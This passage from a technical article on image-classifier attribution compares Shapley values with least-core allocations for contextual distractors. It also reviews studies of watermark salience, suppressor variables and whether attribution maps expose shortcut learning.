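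Nagarajan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the difference between the two values. Their theorem applies to a contextual distractor whose average effect never rises as more of the image becomes visible. Let r_j be its average effect when j of the m other regions are visible, and let ε* be the smallest possible ε. Every allocation in the least core then satisfies

Shapley value − least-core value ≥ [ Σ_{j=0}^{m} (r_j − r_m) ] / (m + 1) − ε*

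In the example, the average effects are 2, 2 and −1. The limit is (3 + 3 + 0)/3 − 1.5 = 0.5, which equals the difference between 1 and 0.5. In general, the difference must be large when the region helps a lot in sparse images and hurts in the full one. But if ε* is also large, the limit can fall below zero, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

### The red marker and the burning stove

To look for this effect in trained networks, the researchers added a red marker to every dog photo, 30% of cat photos and no bird photos. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to distinguish the three animals, then explained the "cat" logit of cat photos that had the marker. When the visible patches gave little evidence for "cat", revealing the marker raised the transformer's logit by 0.92 on average, perhaps because the marker ruled out "bird". When the evidence was strong, revealing the marker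 lowered the logit by 1.33. The ResNet-50's logit changed less, by +0.35 and −0.37.

The average Shapley value of a marker patch was 0.42 for the transformer and 0.22 for ResNet-50. The corresponding least-core values were −0.22 and 0.04. For the transformer, the marker therefore supports "cat" according to the Shapley value but not according to the least-core value.

The researchers also examined ordinary ImageNet photos. They started from Salient ImageNet, a collection of features that ImageNet classifiers may use, and kept those that most human annotators had judged not to be part of the main object. In one photo of a stove, revealing the fire when much of the stove was already visible lowered the "stove" logit from 9.00 to 7.80, but the fire had a Shapley value of 3.60 and a least-core value of 0.85. In a photo of a flagpole, revealing the flag lowered the logit from 9.87 to 7.05, but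 the flag had a Shapley value of 3.76 and a least-core value of 1.77.

| Network | Regions | Average Shapley value | Average least-core value | Regions with higher Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 354 contextual distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 200 control regions | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| Vision transformer | 108 contextual distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| Vision transformer | 200 control regions | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

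The researchers kept a region as a distractor only if, on average, it raised the score in weaker contexts and lowered it in stronger ones. They removed regions with this pattern from the controls and selected the cat photos in a similar way. The results therefore do not show how often this reversal happens in ordinary photos.

The experiments also do not test the theorem exactly as the researchers proved it. The proof uses the coalition in which everything except the distractor is visible. The experiments could not include all coalitions, so the researchers sampled them by showing each patch with probability one half. With 49 or 64 patches, such a sample will almost never contain the coalition used in the proof.

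### Problems with the least core

The same three researchers, Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, examine the method's weaknesses in a companion paper, *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026). They point out that the least core usually contains many allocations. In the cat example, the background always receives 0.5, but the two object parts can each receive anything from 1 to 3.5 as long as they add up to 4.5.

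The choice can matter much more. One of their artificial games has four useful players, which add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to the score, and two distractors, which add 5 each. A bonus of 60 applies if all the useful players are present without any distractor.

| Player | Shapley value | Least core, first solution found | Least core, smallest sum of squares | Least core, nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, adds 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
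| Useful, adds 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, adds 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, adds 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |

All three least-core allocations have the same largest shortfall, 30. The first is simply what the optimisation software returned, and it gives opposite signs to two identical distractors. The nucleolus also minimises the second-largest shortfall, then the third, and so on. It is the only one that both treats the distractors alike and ranks the useful players correctly.

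Computing the nucleolus is slow. With 16 players, half of the runs hit the one-hour limit, and the rest took 36 minutes on average. Kera and colleagues propose an approximation, the entropic least core, that took about 5 seconds. It replaces the largest shortfall with a smooth function of all the shortfalls, which has a single best solution. However, their speed tests still used every coalition, which is impossible for a photo with 50 superpixels.

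Sampling coalitions makes distractors harder to find. In 60 artificial games with 10 or 14 players, Kera and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the distractors below the other players, where 1 is a perfect score. With all coalitions, the least-core allocation with the smallest sum of squares scored 1.00, and Shapley values scored 0.79. With 10% of the coalitions, the scores fell to 0.88 and 0.55. The red-marker experiment sampled a much smaller share, about 6,400 of more than 10¹⁹ coalitions.

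One defence of Shapley values is that the fire does help the network recognise a stove when little of the stove is visible, and an average over all contexts should include this help. Nagarajan and colleagues present the least core as a complement to Shapley values rather than a replacement. They also tested two weighting schemes that give nearly complete images more weight in the average, applying each to both networks in the marker experiment. In all four cases, the marker's average value fell as this weight increased, and in three it dropped below the least-core value at the highest weight. They warn that such averages can miss help that a region gives only in sparse images.

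An analyst can check whether the background lowers the full photo's score by hiding the background and comparing the two scores. This takes one extra run of the classifier and doesn't require the least core. In the cat example, the full photo scores 5 and the photo without its background scores 6, a difference of 5 − 6 = −1. Reporting this difference next to the background share of 20% shows readers that the background raises the score in some partial images but lowers it in the complete one.

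### Conspicuous watermarks

A second objection is that attribution may follow whatever stands out in the image, regardless of what the classifier learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,600 photos of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark of a logo and text. They trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the photos, with 25 training runs for each. In one version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it was a clue to the class. In another, half of each class had it, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks.

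The table shows the probability, in percent, that a network gives a random dog photo a higher "dog" score than a random cat photo.

| Watermarks in training | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on half of each class | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each class | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row clearly used the watermark as a shortcut, since their performance fell by 13 points when the watermark no longer helped predict the class. An attribution method that detects shortcuts should therefore assign much more credit to the watermark in these networks than in the others.

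Clark and colleagues tested five pixel-level attribution methods, including two versions of LRP. For each photo, they divided the average absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. The ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, regardless of how the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark in the test photo explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

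The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. When Clark and colleagues included these networks in the comparison, the type of training explained 8% to 31% of the variation. Training therefore had some effect on attribution, but in the wrong direction for finding shortcuts. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, also highlighted the watermark.

The researchers found a similar pattern with brightness. They trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles, and in one version they darkened half the animal photos and brightened half the vehicle photos. For four of the five methods, the credit given to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test photo was and differed little between types of training.

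#### Attribution to a watermark that is no clue

Some of the attribution to the watermark in these networks may be correct. The networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean photos but 87.1 when half of each class had a watermark, so the watermark affected their output. Clark and colleagues require an important feature to be statistically associated with the class, but Shapley values and most other attribution methods measure how much a feature changes the network's output score. By that standard, a watermark that changes the score should receive attribution even if it contains no information about cats or dogs.

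The attribution scores are harder to defend in this way for the networks trained with uninformative watermarks. Those networks' performance barely depended on the watermark, but its pixels still received about twice the average attribution.

The study also casts doubt on the best-known discovery made with LRP, the watermark on the horse photos, because Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings. A watermark visible in the attribution map would have been weak evidence by itself. But the original researchers also removed the watermark, and the classifier then failed, a result that does not depend on the map.

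### Visibility when whole regions are hidden

None of the five methods hides regions, so it is unclear how far the result applies to superpixel maps. There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect.

Several pixel-level methods depend directly on pixel values, which can make a background score misleading. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, a bright pixel gets more attribution than a dark one with the same gradient. Clark and colleagues repeated the watermark experiment with the colour code reversed, so that zero meant white. The photos looked the same, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave watermarked areas less attribution than the same areas without a watermark. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave them more. A superpixel's Shapley value does not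 involve this multiplication, so a bright watermark gets a value of zero if revealing it never changes the classifier's score.

The other reason is that absolute values prevent positive and negative attribution from cancelling out. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built networks by hand so that they knew exactly which pixels mattered. DeepSHAP, a pixel-level method, found the right pixels but gave some positive values and others negative ones, even when they were close together and had similar colours. If such values average zero over a watermark, the ratio used by Clark and colleagues can still be high, whereas hiding the whole watermark measures only its net effect.

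Hiding regions does not fully solve the problem, because covering a bright patch with black or grey changes the image more than covering a dull one. The score can really change as a result, even if the patch was not a clue in training.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on images with planted cues. They used photos of bird species that are easy to confuse and assigned the labels at random, so the birds contained no information about the label. They altered all photos with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, blur or noise. To do much better than chance, a network had to use the alteration.

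Of the 100 trained networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy. In these networks, nearly all attribution should have fallen on the altered areas, which covered 40% of the image. SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution there, about halfway between an even spread (40%) and a perfect map (100%). The test shows that a large part of the attribution can fall on uninformative areas, but not whether visible details in those areas caused this.

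The traffic-sign study by Sielemann and colleagues is closer to the watermark experiment, because it used KernelSHAP on the same test images for networks trained differently. Making the background a clue changed the attribution much less than the choice of network did, which resembles the small effect of training in the watermark study. But the clue hardly affected accuracy either, so the small change in attribution may have been correct.

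The response was much larger in the radar study by Li and colleagues, where evening out the clutter's brightness in training nearly eliminated the clutter's share of the attribution in one network. This shows that region-based Shapley values can respond strongly to what a network learned. Researchers could measure how much visibility adds by running KernelSHAP on the three groups of networks from the watermark study.

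An analyst can make a simpler check on her own classifier. If a watermark has a Shapley value of 0.9, she can replace it with an unfamiliar logo of the same size and brightness and recalculate the value. If the logo gets 0.8, most of the watermark's value probably comes from how conspicuous it is. If the logo gets 0.1, the classifier is responding to something specific about the watermark.

### Suppressor variables

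A background that contains no information about the class can still improve a classifier's predictions. If it reveals a disturbance that also affects an informative input, the model can use it to subtract that disturbance. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Clark and colleagues stress that an optimal model must use suppressors when they are available.

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish pale animals from dark ones by the brightness of the coat. Relative to the average, a pale coat adds 1 to the brightness and a dark coat subtracts 1. The light adds 3 on a bright day and subtracts 3 on a dull one. The coat's measured brightness is the sum of the two effects, while the ground behind the animal shows only the light. The best score for "pale" is

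score = brightness of coat − brightness of ground

The light cancels out, so the classifier is always right. The ground alone does not help it guess the class, because bright and dull days are equally common for both kinds of animal. But without the ground, the classifier would call every animal pale on a bright day and dark on a dull day, and would be right only half the time.

The Shapley values for a pale animal, with average brightness as the baseline, are:

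| Light | Coat | Ground | Score | Background share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright day | +4 | −3 | 1 | 0% |
| Dull day | −2 | +3 | 1 | 100% |

The background's share rises from 0% to 100% although the classifier, the animal and the score are the same. The Shapley values are correct, since the classifier depends on the ground. It would be a mistake to read 100% as evidence of a shortcut, or 0% as evidence that the background doesn't matter.

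The signs of the Shapley values can help distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor. A shortcut such as snow in wolf photos should usually push the score towards the same class. In the example above, the ground pushes the score in opposite directions on different days, and its average value for pale animals is zero. An analyst should therefore look at how the signed values vary within a class before averaging them. She can also train a classifier on the backgrounds alone. If it does no better than guessing while the original classifier depends on the background, a suppressor is a likely explanation.

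Removing the background to correct such a classifier would make it worse. Clark and colleagues make the same point about their networks trained with uninformative watermarks. If these networks use the watermark's pixels to recover the part of the photo underneath, there is no shortcut to remove. But their measurements do not show that suppression caused the high attribution. If it had, the ratio should have been higher in these networks than in networks trained without watermarks, but it was lower.

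A suppressor can also fail in a new setting. If the animals stand on snow that adds 2 to the ground's brightness, the score of a pale animal falls from 1 to −1, and the classifier labels it dark. Suppression explains why a network uses the background, but the analyst still has to test whether suppression works where people will use the classifier.

### Shortcuts nobody suspected

A map would be most useful if it revealed a shortcut that nobody was looking for. In the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who had received no warning failed to reject defective classifiers, which suggests that such shortcuts are difficult to find with maps. The same paper compares the maps directly, using X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs.

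The researchers first tested whether the networks used the planted cue. They added it to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction changed to the class linked to the cue. They treated a network as reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time and as clean if less than 10%. They then measured the visual similarity of maps on a scale where 1 means identical. The table gives the range of similarity scores across four gradient-based methods when the cue was a text tag.

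| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network with tag, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Clean network with tag, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Reliant and clean networks, both without tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

For dog photos, the maps resembled the ideal map almost equally whether or not the network used the tag. With the simplest gradient method, the clean network's maps came slightly closer (0.76 against 0.71). An analyst who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that a clean network used it. This result agrees with the later watermark study and again concerns pixel-level maps.

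The last row represents the case where an analyst has no images with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reliably alert her to the problem. The numbers are hard to interpret, though, because maps from two clean networks might also differ this much.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* criticises these similarity measures for a related reason. In a test with simple shapes, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the first row, close to the 1.000 of a perfect explanation. The paper replaces the human observer with a second network that learns to tell from a map whether a classifier relies on a planted cue. Each cue has 100 reliant and 100 clean classifiers, with 30 of each kept for the final test, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

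| Planted cue | Correct, flat shapes | Correct, 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 99.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 98.7% |

For the 3D shapes, the second network was at least 98% accurate even on maps of images that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it, although people could see nothing unusual in these maps. The maps therefore contain more information about shortcuts than people can use. But the second network learned from many classifiers that were known to have or lack the shortcut, and an analyst who has one classifier and doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such examples. The test also used Integrated Gradients on artificial pictures, so it does not show how much information a superpixel map of a photo contains.

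One result from the user study slightly favours the maps. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who had received no warning, the median rating with attribution maps was 4 for the clean classifier and 3 for the defective one. Without any explanation, it was 4 for both. The maps seem to have made people more cautious about the defective classifier, but not enough to reject it. Only about half of the participants had trained a machine learning model, so specialists might do better.

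A background share can draw attention to a cue the analyst does not recognise, but only if the cue appears in the photos she examines. If 2% of photos have a watermark, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. If instead nearly every photo of a class has the cue, the analyst has few photos for checking what happens without it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that groups of images without the shortcut are often underrepresented.

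Someone who already suspects a particular cue has an easier task. Adebayo and colleagues advise calculating attributions on images that contain the cue, for the class linked to it. In the red-marker experiment, this would mean explaining the "dog" logit, because a map for "cat" shows only the marker's side effect on another class.

Some cues, such as blur, do not belong to any region. Adebayo and colleagues found that both the gradient-based maps and the method that tests for named concepts had trouble with a blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. They note that a method that finds concepts by segmenting images could discover a tag but not the blur. Superpixels have the same limitation, and a blur baseline makes it worse because it hardly changes an already blurred background.
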